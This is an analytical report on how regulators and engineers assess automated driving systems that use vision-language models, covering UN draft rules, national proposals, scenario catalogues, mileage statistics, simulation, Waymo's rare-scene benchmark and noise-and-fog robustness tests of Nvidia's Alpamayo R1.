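The rules specify when a vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how it gets there or where it stops. Under proposed wording in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the vehicle should come to a full stop with the parking brake on. Canada has proposed listing a traffic lane, a shoulder and a parking spot as possible stopping places. A taxi in fog could therefore reach the required condition while blocking a lane.

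Authorities might not hear about a vehicle that stops in an unsafe place. SAE's *ADS* (2026) points out that manufacturers need not report a mitigated risk condition reached in such a place, and that the regulation does not define an unsafe place. In October 2026 the United Kingdom also asked what obligations a vehicle has after it has stopped, and gave three options for what a driverless feature should record after leaving its ODD.

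These provisions apply when fog takes the taxi outside its operational design domain. At the burst main, the taxi is still inside that domain, so only the general performance requirements apply.

### How authorities check the claims

In March 2026 Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the World Forum that the regulations rely more on management systems, safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. The remark is in the session report reproduced in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) by UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum.

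The safety management system is the manufacturer's set of procedures for controlling risk from development through to vehicles in service, with periodic internal and external audits. The safety case must show that a particular feature is free from unreasonable risk, using evidence from simulation, track tests and road tests together. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), an amendment from June, requires manufacturers to document the scope and limits of each set of simulation tools. Authorities assess the safety case and may run their own tests.

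Three features of this approach matter for a general model:

- **Foreseeable situations.** The safety case must cover "reasonably foreseeable" situations, but the Alliance objects that the draft does not specify how many scenarios are enough. That number is harder to settle for handwritten signs than for rain.
- **Suppliers.** The manufacturer must manage safety requirements through its supply chain. The Alliance warns that car makers often cannot see far into that chain. A licensed VLM is a clear case.
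- **Review.** The draft requires an independent review, but according to the Alliance it does not settle whether the reviewer must come from outside the company. Consumer Reports fears that without real independence a safety case could become a "documentation exercise". Even an external reviewer would need to understand VLMs.

After release, the manufacturer must notify authorities promptly of critical occurrences, send short-term reports on significant ones and report periodically on wider trends. It must also investigate occurrences and update its hazard analysis with the findings. UN News (2026) adds that vehicles must carry a data recorder. Investigators would need the camera images and the VLM's output, as well as speed and braking data, to explain a misread gesture, so a prudent manufacturer would keep all of them.

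The European Commission has proposed amendments to this part of the rules, including measurable criteria for classifying occurrences and a recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. The recovery plan would be relevant to a faulty VLM update, which could give every taxi the same weakness overnight.

### What the texts say about artificial intelligence

In *ADS* (2025), CLEPA, the association of European suppliers, and OICA, the association of the world's vehicle manufacturers, asked for clarification of the GTR draft's statement on the use of artificial intelligence. The duties do not depend on the kind of software. Sidley notes that the draft mandates no specific technology, and CLEPA calls the result "strictly technology-neutral" in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026).

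A VLM therefore faces the same test as a detector or a set of hand-written rules. The vehicle must be free from unreasonable risk. Like UL 4600's goals, this test still applies when designs change, and a manufacturer cannot escape the regulation by arguing over whether its software counts as AI. But because the test is the same for all software, it gives an assessor little help in deciding what evidence to demand about a VLM, such as error rates for gestures or results with reworded questions. The drafters have recognised at least part of this problem, since they list "end-to-end AI" as further work.

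### What the drafters left for the second phase

In May 2026 the drafting group listed a taxonomy for describing ODDs among the topics that the original texts had not addressed. Manufacturers must therefore describe the ODD for now without a common UN vocabulary. Suppose one country approves a taxi for "light rain", meaning less than 2.5 mm an hour, and a second country recognises the approval but uses the phrase for anything below 4 mm an hour. The second country would expect the taxi to drive in heavier rain than the approval covers.

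The Alliance doubts that the GTR needs more detail, because ISO 34503 already covers ODD specification and a loosely defined ODD gives the manufacturer more to validate. That does give manufacturers a reason to be precise, but a company can keep a precise ODD internally and submit a vague one, and ISO's vocabulary helps an approval authority only if the manufacturer uses it. A UN taxonomy could adopt the ISO one, but it would still lack entries for meaning and authority unless the drafters added them.

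The Alliance also wants a practical way to change an ODD after certification, without full recertification for every small adjustment. That is reasonable for a taxi service adding ten similar streets. A new version of the VLM is harder, because it can change where the taxi drives safely even if the written ODD stays the same. The list for the second phase includes system updates and their thresholds, remote assistance, and the response to priority vehicles and road safety agents.

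The new working group holds its first session in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026. Its mandate provides for at least two rounds of amendments, with intermediate drafts by January 2028 and final ones by January 2029. Proposals must remain performance-based and technology-neutral, which could make it hard to write requirements specific to one kind of AI.

### Japan's plan for end-to-end systems

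At the drafting group's October 2026 meeting in Sydney, Japan proposed a process for considering rules for end-to-end systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, governments would first identify the main issues, then discuss them and consider whether these systems need their own requirements, and finally draft amendments based on the conclusions.

Japan credits end-to-end systems with responding flexibly to traffic and with costing less because they depend less on high-definition maps. But it is concerned that people can see little of how the model decides, that results are hard to reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the root cause of an accident.

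Opaque decisions make it harder for the manufacturer to explain in its safety case how the system works. Poor reproducibility weakens an authority's own tests. A car that mishandles a scene in one run out of ten will still pass three independent runs in a row 73 per cent of the time (0.9³). If investigators cannot find the cause of a crash, the manufacturer learns less from the crash report about what to change.

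The plan does not yet set any limits because it contains no requirements. Japan's definition covers a single AI model that performs the whole driving task, so it would exclude a VLM that advises a separate planner, although that design can be just as opaque. Governments that want to address the three concerns would do better to apply any new requirement to every learned component that can change the vehicle's path.

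### The Dutch proposal for an AI management system

The Netherlands presented a broader idea to the UN's group on AI in vehicles, which met on 26 and 27 October. As GlobalAutoRegs describes it, manufacturers would run an AI management system alongside their existing systems for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. The AI system would cover the data life cycle, model development, verification and validation, change control, and monitoring in operation. The Netherlands wants to regulate AI through these organisational processes instead of requiring product-specific AI tests or a new approval each time a model changes.

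The two proposals would reach different systems.

| System | Japan's definition of end-to-end | Dutch management system |
|---|---|---|
| VLM adviser with a separate planner | Outside | Inside |
| VLA that performs the whole driving task | Inside | Inside |
| End-to-end network trained only on driving data | Inside | Inside |
| Off-board model that labels training data | Outside | Probably inside, as part of the data life cycle |

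An auditor examining the taxi's maker could check who approved the VLM's new weights, which recorded scenes the engineers reran and what they did about the failures. That would help with the update problem, though less for a licensed model, because the maker might have no records of the data used before fine-tuning.

The Dutch system would not limit where the VLM may advise or how often it may be wrong. A company could follow every procedure and still release a model that misreads one gesture in twenty, if the company's own criteria allowed that. The Alliance has an interest in lighter regulation, but it correctly makes the same objection to management systems in general, arguing that regulating a process "does not establish a safety performance floor".

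There are still good reasons to avoid fixed tests. A published set of gesture scenes could end up in training data, and models may change faster than governments can agree on new scenes. A requirement to measure dangerous errors on fresh, unpublished scenes and report the rate to the authority would avoid both problems, and could be one of the processes in the Dutch system. Without this or a similar requirement, it would be risky to stop requiring renewed approval for model updates.

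### The United States and China

The United States helped write the GTR but is unlikely to adopt it into law, and Sidley expects that it "almost certainly will not." American safety standards must be objective and measurable, a requirement that a safety case does not easily meet. In its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, explained that a country that cannot incorporate a GTR notifies the World Forum and gives its reasons.

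NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance. It opened a docket for comments on 31 July 2026 and plans to keep it open until at least 31 July 2027. It intends to publish draft chapters separately and then combine them. Possible subjects include safety cases, safety management systems, remote assistance, emergency responders and work zones. No proposed chapter title mentions the ODD or AI, though either could come up within a chapter. A chapter on work zones could cover flaggers and improvised signs, but manufacturers would be free to ignore its advice.

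Federal rules require companies to report certain crashes. Consumer Reports wants those reports to state whether the system was outside its ODD, whether it used remote assistance, and how many miles were driven. For a VLM adviser, crashes inside the ODD may be more revealing, because a narrower ODD might not have prevented them.

China has chosen a binding standard, GB 44721:2026, which covers Level 3 and Level 4 systems in cars, buses and trucks. China's representative told the UN working party in January that the regulation builds on the GTR draft and adds more detailed provisions. China published the standard on 30 July 2026, and it will apply to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. If the person in a Level 3 car fails to take over, the system must perform a minimum risk manoeuvre and be capable of changing lanes while doing so. The UN texts are less specific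 and leave the manner of stopping to the manufacturer.

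## Scenario catalogues and how much of a domain they cover

The UN rules do not specify how many scenarios a safety case must cover. Engineers test vehicles against a scenario catalogue, an organised list of driving situations.

### From a sentence to a test

*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) proposed three levels of detail for scenarios, which other researchers have widely adopted. Its example is a car following a truck through a motorway curve. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

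| Level | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Words | A car follows a truck in the right lane of a two-lane motorway, in a curve |
| Logical | Ranges of values | Curve radius 600–900 m; car at 0–100 m along the lane; truck at 20–200 m, always ahead of the car |
| Concrete | One value for each parameter | Curve radius 750 m; car at 40 m; truck at 85 m |

At the logical level, "follows" becomes the condition that the truck is further along the lane than the car. A logical scenario can also include how often each value occurs on real roads. Engineers can derive any number of concrete scenarios from it. Only concrete scenarios can run in a simulator or on a track, and to turn one into a test case, engineers have to add the behaviour they expect from the vehicle.

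In practice, a "concrete" scenario can mean one that fixes every attribute or one that fixes every trajectory. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) distinguishes the two. If a scenario fixes a truck's whole trajectory, the truck cannot react when the automated car brakes.

The functional scenario for the man at the burst water main is easy to write: a flagger raises one palm to the taxi and beckons to an oncoming van. For the logical scenario, engineers can readily convert his distance from the taxi and the light level into ranges. But they would also have to express "beckons to the van" as ranges of arm angles and speeds, and they do not know which ranges preserve the meaning. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a review of search methods, describes mismatches between the functional and logical versions of an ODD as a major source of gaps in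 specifications.

### How engineers collect scenarios

Scenarios come from expert knowledge, crash databases and recordings of everyday driving, as Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025) explain in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*. Experts can include a situation that nobody has recorded, but only if they think of it. Crash databases mostly show the mistakes of human drivers, which may differ from a VLM's.

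Recordings also show how often each scenario occurs. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021), for example, contains concrete scenarios from recorded motorway traffic for testing automated lane keeping under UN Regulation 157. With such frequencies, engineers can estimate a vehicle's risk by adding up, over all scenarios in the ODD,

exposure × probability of a crash × severity

If another car cuts in once per 1,000 km, and the simulated vehicle crashes in one cut-in out of 100,000, cut-ins contribute one crash per 100 million km. A scenario missing from the catalogue adds nothing to the estimated total crash rate, so an incomplete catalogue makes the vehicle look safer than it is.

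### The main catalogues

ISO's standards 34501 to 34505 help engineers build scenario catalogues but do not supply a complete one. They cover vocabulary, a safety evaluation framework, the ODD taxonomy described earlier, scenario categories, and how to evaluate scenarios and generate test cases.

The German research project PEGASUS, which ended in 2019, developed a scenario database and test methods for automated motorway driving. Safety Pool, which the University of Warwick helped set up, is a shared database that includes other kinds of road. Most databases cover a limited area and use their own formats. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe a European project, SUNRISE, that lets users search several databases from one place. Its successor, SYNERGIES, is adding measures of how well the selected scenarios cover a given ODD.

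Scenarios in official lists tend to be simpler than real traffic. According to the French study *Driving scenarios for safety demonstration of automated systems*, the scenarios in the EU's regulation mainly involve the automated vehicle and one other actor. The study proposes adding vehicles that hide other road users or block a manoeuvre. The scene at the burst main has at least four actors: the taxi, the flagger, the van and the worker behind the digger.

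Annex 5 of UN Regulation 185 lists behaviours of other road users. According to UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the draft describes the behaviour of animals as specifically as that of pedestrians and cyclists. The group Sentient Futures had proposed including animals in the definition of a road user, and some experts asked whether a vehicle would then have to respond to insects. To turn a listed behaviour into a test, engineers still have to add a place, speeds and an expected response.

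The UN is working on a way to share information about scenarios, not an official catalogue of them. UNECE's *Scenario-based assessments* records that experts at a workshop in Paris in November 2025 moved from the idea of a scenario database to a tool for sharing information. The working party set up a task force on exchanging scenario information in September 2026. The terms proposed in UNECE's *ESRI* gave it two years and barred it from proposing scenarios for regulations or a regulatory database. Under an earlier proposal, UNECE's *Exchange of Scenario-Relevant Information*, countries would share lessons from incident investigations. Such sharing could alert manufacturers elsewhere if one city's driverless taxis misread a flagger, but each manufacturer would still choose its own tests.

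### Covering combinations

Suppose an ODD has 20 attributes with four values each, such as four levels of rain and four of light. The number of combinations is

4²⁰ ≈ 1.1 trillion

At one simulated test per second, testing them all would take about 35,000 years.

Engineers can instead make sure every pair of values occurs in at least one test. There are 190 pairs of attributes with 16 combinations of values each, or 3,040 value pairs, and a single test covers 190 of them. A standard mathematical construction covers all 3,040 in 64 tests, and software can find smaller sets of tests.

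Pairwise testing can be relied on to find a failure only if one value, or two together, are enough to cause it and do so every time. If the VLM misreads a gesture only at night, in rain and when the flagger wears gloves, a pairwise set may never combine all three conditions. The 20 attributes have 72,960 three-way combinations, and each test contains 1,140 of them, so a set of 40 tests covers at most 62.5 per cent.

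Menzel and colleagues note that combinatorial methods generate tests systematically but do not provide a meaningful measure of coverage. Later work offers several measures, and *What Did I Learn?* (2025) explains two that de Gelder and others use. One estimates how much of the ODD the recorded scenarios cover, and the other estimates how much of the recorded driving fits the catalogue's categories. The second could reveal that the catalogue lacks a category for improvised traffic control, but only if the recordings include such a scene and its description captures what is unusual about it.

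A single percentage can also hide a gap in coverage. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) rates scenario generators on six dimensions, including road types and regional traffic rules, and averages the scores with equal weights. A generator with full marks on five dimensions and the lowest mark, 0.1, on regional rules would still score 85 out of 100.

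### Estimating what the catalogue has missed

Engineers can estimate how much driving they must record before a catalogue is likely to contain every category. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, treat this as the coupon collector's problem, the problem of finding how many random draws it takes to collect every type of coupon. Their software sorts recorded motorway scenes into categories and counts how often each occurs. They then add a hypothetical unseen category with a chosen frequency and calculate how many scenes the dataset needs.

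If a scenario category makes up a share p of all scenes, the chance of missing it in n independent scenes is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when n is about 3/p. Engineers therefore need about 30,000 scenes to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a category that occurs once in 10,000. Finer categories describe traffic better but are rarer, so engineers need more data to find them all.

The result also depends on what the software records about each scene. Roßberg and colleagues use the positions and speeds of vehicles, which is reasonable for motorway manoeuvres. On a city street, the same data would show a taxi slowing near road works but omit the gesture and the writing on the board. The dataset could then pass the completeness test even if nobody had checked it for misleading signs.

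### How many miles a safety claim needs

The same arithmetic limits what test driving can prove. If a failure has a small probability p in each mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ᵖⁿ, which falls to 0.05 when pn ≈ 3. After n miles without a failure, engineers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n per mile, a result called the rule of three.

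The US road fatality rate is now roughly 1.1 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a robotaxi's rate is no higher, a company would need

3 / (1.1 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 273 million miles

without a death. One death would raise the requirement to about 431 million miles. Waymo's total of just over 200 million would be too small even without any deaths. The US average also includes drunk drivers, old cars and rural roads, so matching it is a modest standard for a new taxi in a city.

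Model updates make the count harder to interpret. Suppose a fleet drives 5 million miles a week and receives a new model every eight weeks. The fleet then drives 40 million miles with each model. If no one dies in those miles, they support an upper limit of 7.5 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly seven times the US average. If the company restarted the count at each update, it would never reach 273 million miles.

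Restarting from zero is too strict if most of the vehicle is unchanged. Engineers can also count less serious crashes. For a type that human drivers have once per million miles, 3 million miles without one would be enough. But using minor crashes to predict deaths assumes that the ratio between the two stays roughly the same. A new VLM could reduce minor crashes while occasionally sending a taxi onto a closed road, so the company would have to check that assumption after each update.

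### Searching for unlisted scenarios in simulation

Simulation lets engineers test far more situations than they can meet on the road. In an open-loop simulation, software replays a recording and the other cars keep to their recorded paths whatever the tested vehicle does. In a closed-loop simulation, the other cars react to the tested vehicle. Waymo considers closed-loop simulation essential because a driver who sees the tested vehicle brake may brake too, or swerve around it. Such reactions can produce a dangerous situation that nobody wrote into the scenario.

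Waymo (2026) announced a generative world model in February, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. It produces matching camera and lidar data for scenes that may never have occurred. Engineers can control it in several ways:

- They can change the taxi's own driving, for example to see whether it could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding.
- They can rearrange the road, the traffic lights and the other road users.
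- They can describe a change in words, such as snow on a tropical street.

They can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded.

Older simulators reconstruct a recorded street, and according to Waymo, their images break down when the simulated car strays too far from the original route. NVIDIA says its generative simulator, OmniDreams, can depart from the recorded route, for example by showing a right turn at a junction where the recorded car drove straight on.

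Waymo's examples of scenes generated from text prompts include a tornado, a lion and an elephant. The range is impressive, but someone had to think of each situation before writing the prompt. Text prompts are therefore better for testing known rare situations than for discovering new ones. For discovery, it is more useful to run huge numbers of varied closed-loop drives and look for bad outcomes.

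Nobody can watch all those drives, so an automated critic selects the ones worth examining. Waymo's critic reviews millions of road miles each week and tens of billions in simulation. If it raised one false alarm per 10,000 miles, 10 billion simulated miles would produce a million false alarms. Engineers would then have a strong reason to make the critic less sensitive, which would cause it to miss more real problems. A critic can easily detect a collision, but to detect that the taxi has disobeyed a flagger, it must itself interpret the flagger's gesture. If the critic and the taxi's VLM learned from similar data, they may make the same mistake.

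The search also depends on how accurate the simulator is. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a study independent of Waymo, Fremont, Kim and colleagues chose test cases in a conventional simulator and repeated them on a track with a real car. About 62 per cent of the cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, and about 93 per cent of those that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track. Simulation therefore helped to find dangerous cases but missed a few. The number of track tests was small, and the study predates generative world models. Waymo's announcement includes no comparable test of its own model.

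Op den Camp and de Gelder argue that test results count as evidence in a safety case only if somebody has validated the tools, including the sensor models and the simulated people. For the flagger, validation would have to show that the VLM makes the same mistakes with generated hands as with real ones, because a picture that looks realistic to a person can still lead the model to make different mistakes.

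### Between the tested points

A simulator can run only some of the concrete scenarios within a logical one. Engineers can often use physics to infer the results of the others. If a car can stop within 20 metres from 30 km/h, it can also do so from 25 km/h on the same surface. But no similar rule lets them use a VLM's answer at one distance from a flagger to predict its answer at another.

Suppose engineers test the taxi every 5 metres from 10 to 60 metres, and the VLM misreads the gesture only between 31 and 33 metres. The taxi would pass all 11 tests. With random distances, it would take about 74 tests to have a 95 per cent chance of finding the error. The problem also affects conventional systems. *Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) cites earlier work in which testing on a regular grid missed scenarios more critical than any simulated.

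Engineers can test distance and light by sampling values at random and adding tests near any failure. To test the wording of the detour sign at the burst water main in the same way, they would first have to decide what counts as a random detour sign.

### A catalogue of rare scenes

Waymo has published a large collection of the unusual scenes that manufacturers want general models to handle. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes 4,021 driving segments of 20 seconds each, in 11 groups. The construction group includes uniformed people directing traffic.

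In one case study, software searched 6.39 million miles of driving for unusual scenes and selected 6,888 miles. Human reviewers kept about 30 per cent of those, or 0.03 per cent of the total. At that rate, a fleet meets about 300 miles of unusual driving in every million, and Waymo says its vehicles handle "one in a million" events every week. As with the many rare hazards that Koopman and Widen describe, a catalogue can contain thousands of unusual scenes and still lack most of those the fleet will meet next year.

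The benchmark also needs a way to judge a model's planned path. Average displacement error, the mean distance between the planned path and the one actually driven, penalises safe alternatives, so Xu and colleagues had experts rate three possible paths per scene from 0 to 10. A model's path receives an expert's rating if it stays close enough to the rated path, and a lower score if it strays further away. In one of their examples, a model turned right where every rated path turned left, and it received the lowest possible score, 4.

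This floor makes averages hard to interpret. A model that scored 9 in four-fifths of scenes and 4 in the rest would average 8.0, the same as a model that scored 8 in every scene, but it could be much more dangerous. The benchmark is also open-loop, so it does not show what would have happened after a bad decision.

### When the test becomes training data

Xu and colleagues released the expert ratings for the 479 validation segments and kept those for the 1,505 test segments hidden. Developers soon began training on the public ratings. *DriveMA* (2026) reports using an official set of 479 expert-scored samples for reinforcement learning, with the benchmark's score as the reward. Training on these scenes is legitimate, but they can no longer be used to test the resulting model independently.

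The effect is visible in *MindVLA-U1* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a model from Li Auto and university researchers. The paper reported a validation score of 8.20, above the 8.13 for the path actually driven, and described this as surpassing experienced human drivers. The researchers reached 8.20 by training the model to maximise the score, which raised it by 0.37 points on the validation set but by only 0.10 on the hidden test set, from 7.77 to 7.87. The two sets contain different mixes of scenes, which may explain part of the difference. The human comparison is also loose, because Waymo's recordings include both manual and autonomous driving.

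The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) warns that reward-based training can overfit a benchmark's thresholds. A general model's web training data may also include published scenes. Results on hidden scenes are therefore much stronger evidence, at least until developers use repeated submissions to tune their models to those scenes.

### Whether broad pretraining helps with rare scenes

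Supporters of general models reply that a catalogue does not need to contain every unusual case if the model has learned about the world from other data. The training data for a road-only detector may not include a sofa in the lane, but a VLM's training data probably includes thousands of sofas. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team and Huazhong University of Science and Technology, makes this argument and adds that no finite driving dataset can represent every rare situation. It also warns that extensive training on driving can erase general knowledge, so its developers mixed general images and text into the driving data.

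Scores on Waymo's hidden test scenes give this argument only limited support.

| Model | Language model? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| NaiveEMMA, Waymo's baseline | Yes | 7.53 |
| Swin-Trajectory | No | 7.54 |
| UniPlan | No | 7.78 |
| MindVLA-U1, after reinforcement learning | Yes | 7.87 |
| Qwen-Drive-1.0 | Yes | 7.91 |
| Poutine | Yes | 7.99 |
| RAP | No | 8.04 |
| DriveMA-4B | Yes | 8.08 |

Waymo's baseline is Gemini, fine-tuned only on the benchmark's 2,037 training segments. It scored about the same as Swin-Trajectory, a lightweight network, despite its far broader pretraining. The baseline was deliberately simple and used no earlier camera frames, so it probably understates what Gemini could do. At the top of the table, *DriveMA* reports a lead of only 0.036 points over RAP, which has no language model.

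However, Huang and colleagues list RAP's image encoder as DINOv3, a general vision model from Meta. RAP's high score therefore suggests that a planner can do without language, but leaves open whether it also can do without broad pretraining on images.

Language models may make better use of varied data than diffusion planners, which generate paths from random noise. Xu and colleagues found that adding other driving datasets clearly helped the language-based entries but did little for the diffusion-based planners. They suggest that reasoning in words helps a model carry knowledge from one dataset to another. But the entries also differed in their prompts and reinforcement learning, so the cause is uncertain.

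*DRIFT* (2026) provides a more controlled comparison, in closed-loop simulation. Its developers trained the same driving model with and without an earlier stage in which it learned to answer questions about road scenes. With the extra stage, pedestrian collisions fell from seven to two, and the score in scenarios with vulnerable road users rose from 94.13 to 97.75. The overall score rose by only 0.49 points, which the developers call modest given the variation between runs. With only nine collisions in total, a split at least this favourable would occur about 9 per cent of the time even if the extra stage made no difference.

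Even this result does not isolate the effect of general web data, because the preliminary questions were about driving. A better experiment would be to train the same planner with and without web pretraining, test both versions on hidden scenes, and count how often each receives the lowest score. The number of these failures in scenes with people directing traffic would be more useful to the taxi's maker than another average.

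## Controlled experiments with degraded inputs

A scenario catalogue varies what happens on the road, but researchers can also keep the scene the same and degrade the model's input. They run a driving model on recorded images and on copies with added fog or noise, then compare the outputs. Light and visibility are already ODD attributes, so these experiments could show the light and visibility levels at which a general model stops working, which would give it a measured component domain.

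### Alpamayo R1 under noise, fog and darkness

The most detailed experiments of this kind used Alpamayo R1, a VLA that Nvidia presented in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). It has 10 billion parameters and publicly available weights. It uses several camera views and the car's recent motion to generate a short explanation and a path of 64 points covering the next 6.4 seconds. A typical explanation is "Slow down because the lead vehicle is braking ahead".

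In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) ran the model on 1,996 clips of real driving, first with clean images and then with eight alterations. Both work for Nvidia, so the company was testing its own model. They altered all camera views together and measured the average displacement error against the path actually driven. In the table, σ is the standard deviation of the random change to each pixel.

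| Images | Mean error (m) | Explanations that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.00 | – |
| Noise, σ = 10 | 2.01 | 18.1% |
| Noise, σ = 30 | 2.07 | 35.0% |
| Noise, σ = 50 | 2.16 | 45.4% |
| Noise, σ = 70 | 2.30 | 52.7% |
| 40% of normal brightness | 2.06 | 39.0% |
| 160% of normal brightness | 2.06 | 31.9% |
| Light fog, visibility about 500 m | 2.06 | 16.9% |
| Dense fog, visibility about 100 m | 2.09 | 33.8% |

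Even the heaviest noise added only 0.30 m to the mean error. A rule that continued straight ahead at the current speed had an error of 6.32 m. But the mean can stay low while a few plans become much worse, and it combines manoeuvres that may need very different amounts of visual detail.

### Noise limits by manoeuvre

A follow-up from June 2026 by the same two researchers, *When and How Severely*, sorts the results by manoeuvre. They let the mean error rise by up to 15 per cent. The noise limit for a manoeuvre is the highest tested σ at which

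mean error with noise < 1.15 × mean error on clean images

For all clips together, the limit is 50. The table adds the increase in metres that the 15 per cent budget allows.

| Manoeuvre | Clips | Clean error (m) | Allowed increase (m) | Noise limit | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudging right around an obstacle | 7 | 1.94 | 0.29 | 30 | 30–70 |
| Lane keeping | 213 | 1.31 | 0.20 | 50 | 10–70 |
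| Following a vehicle | 475 | 1.75 | 0.26 | 50 | 30–70 |
| Passing | 177 | 1.54 | 0.23 | 70 | 30–70 |
| Turning right | 40 | 3.11 | 0.47 | 70 | 50–70 |
| Stop signals | 302 | 2.47 | 0.37 | 70 | 50–70 |
| Intersections | 344 | 2.12 | 0.32 | 70 | 50–70 |

The researchers attribute the pattern to differences in the precision each manoeuvre requires. A traffic light is a high-contrast object that remains visible through heavy noise, whereas following a vehicle requires continuous distance estimates. They conclude that a single limit of 50 unnecessarily restricts the four well-sampled manoeuvres that tolerate 70.

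The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for the differences is weak. The researchers calculated confidence intervals by resampling the clips with replacement 10,000 times and recalculating each limit. The interval for lane keeping covers the whole tested range, and the limit for stop signals reached 70 in only 56 per cent of the samples. Because the researchers tested only four noise levels, a tiny change in error can also move a limit from 50 to 70. At σ = 70, the mean error over the 1,558 clips in the table was 2.214 m, against a budget of 2.209 m. If the mean error had been about half a centimetre lower, the overall limit would also have been 70, and no manoeuvre would have had a higher limit. However, the researchers report that the gap persists with budgets of 10 and 20 per cent.

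The relative budget may also explain part of the difference between manoeuvres. Alpamayo R1 was less accurate at stop signals to begin with, so a 15 per cent budget allowed 0.37 m of extra error there but only 0.20 m in lane keeping. In the earlier paper, Priyadershi and Frtunikj found that the error at stop signals rose by up to 0.36 m, the largest increase for any manoeuvre with at least 100 clips. If stop signals had also been allowed only 0.20 m, their limit might well have been below 70.

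Even if each manoeuvre had a firm limit, the limits would be hard to apply separately. A taxi has to keep its lane to reach a stop signal, so the lowest limit on a route applies to the whole trip, and little of the supposedly wasted capacity could be used in practice.

### Six bands of severity

The follow-up also measures how far the path moves when the explanation changes, which happened in 5,443 of the 15,968 pairs of clean and altered runs across all eight alterations. The researchers fitted a mixture of bell curves to the deviations between the clean and altered paths in those 5,443 pairs, and six curves fitted best.

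The deviations cannot be average distances between the two paths. Under the heaviest noise they come to about 16 m on average. Yet the clean and altered paths lie, on average, only 2.00 m and 2.30 m from the driven path, so they can be at most 4.3 m apart. The formula in *Lost in Fog* instead suggests a combined figure for all 64 points:

d = √(|p₁ − q₁|² + … + |p₆₄ − q₆₄|²)

where pᵢ and qᵢ are matching points on the two paths. A constant gap of 1 m then gives d = 8 m, so dividing by 8 gives a typical gap.

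| Band | Mean deviation d (m) | Typical gap (m) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | 5.3 | 0.7 | 35% |
| C1 | 16.0 | 2.0 | 31% |
| C2 | 29.4 | 3.7 | 17% |
| C3 | 47.2 | 5.9 | 11% |
| C4 | 76.0 | 9.5 | 4% |
| C5 | 124.2 | 15.5 | 1% |

On this reading, Priyadershi and Frtunikj overstate the danger in the earlier paper when they say that a deviation above 5 m is enough to carry a car across several lanes at highway speed. Such a deviation, which occurred in 70.6 per cent of clips under the heaviest noise, corresponds to a typical gap of about 0.6 m.

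The six bands may not be six kinds of failure either. Fitting a smooth distribution with a long tail can also take several bell curves, and the bands' steadily shrinking shares look much like such a tail. The researchers treat the bands as a summary of this dataset and make no claim about decisions inside the model.

Bands C4 and C5 count as severe. They contain 11.8 per cent of the changed pairs at stop signals (about 71 pairs) and 2.9 per cent in lane keeping (about 13), a fourfold difference. The researchers suggest that a stop signal leads to an all-or-nothing decision, so errors are rare but large. One clip can contribute up to eight pairs, so the 13 lane-keeping pairs could come from as few as two clips. The researchers give no confidence intervals for these shares.

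The same severe cases make up about 2.9 per cent of all altered runs at stop signals and 0.8 per cent in lane keeping, so the ratio does not depend on counting only changed explanations.

However, a large deviation is not necessarily dangerous. If one plan continues at 36 km/h while the other brakes steadily to a stop over 6.4 seconds, the deviation is about 117 m, close to the mean of the top band. It is the same whether the noise made the car run a red light or stop needlessly at a green one. If a plan instead drifts sideways by 3.5 m, a full lane width, over the same period, the deviation is about 16 m, which is in the second-mildest band even if the drift leads into oncoming traffic. Lane keeping therefore scores better on this measure because its mistakes are mostly sideways, which may explain part of the fourfold difference.

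### The two-dimensional envelope

The follow-up proposes that an ODD should contain two numbers for each manoeuvre s: the noise limit σ\*(s), and the share of severe deviations among runs with a changed explanation, P(s). The planner is acceptable for that manoeuvre if

σ ≤ σ\*(s) and P(s) ≤ π\*

where π\* is the highest acceptable share of severe deviations. The researchers leave the choice of π\* to whoever sets the acceptable risk to society.

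With π\* at 5 per cent, lane keeping and following would be acceptable up to σ = 50, and passing up to σ = 70. Stop signals, intersections (8.8 per cent) and right turns (6.8 per cent) would fail at every noise level, even σ = 10, because P(s) pools all four noise levels with the fog, dark and bright images and so does not vary with σ. An engineer could not use P(s) to find the noise level at which stop signals become acceptable.

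A better version would calculate the share of severe outcomes at each noise level and set the limit where both criteria hold. It would also define severity by what happens on the road, such as colliding or running a red light. The researchers acknowledge that their bands only stand in for such outcomes.

There is good reason to limit both the mean deviation and the share of severe cases. Among pairs with changed explanations, the mean deviation was similar for the heaviest noise (23.3 m) and the brighter images (21.0 m), but the share of severe cases was 7.5 per cent for the noise and 4.9 per cent for the brighter images. A limit on the mean alone would treat the two conditions as nearly equal.

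### Whether the explanation follows the image

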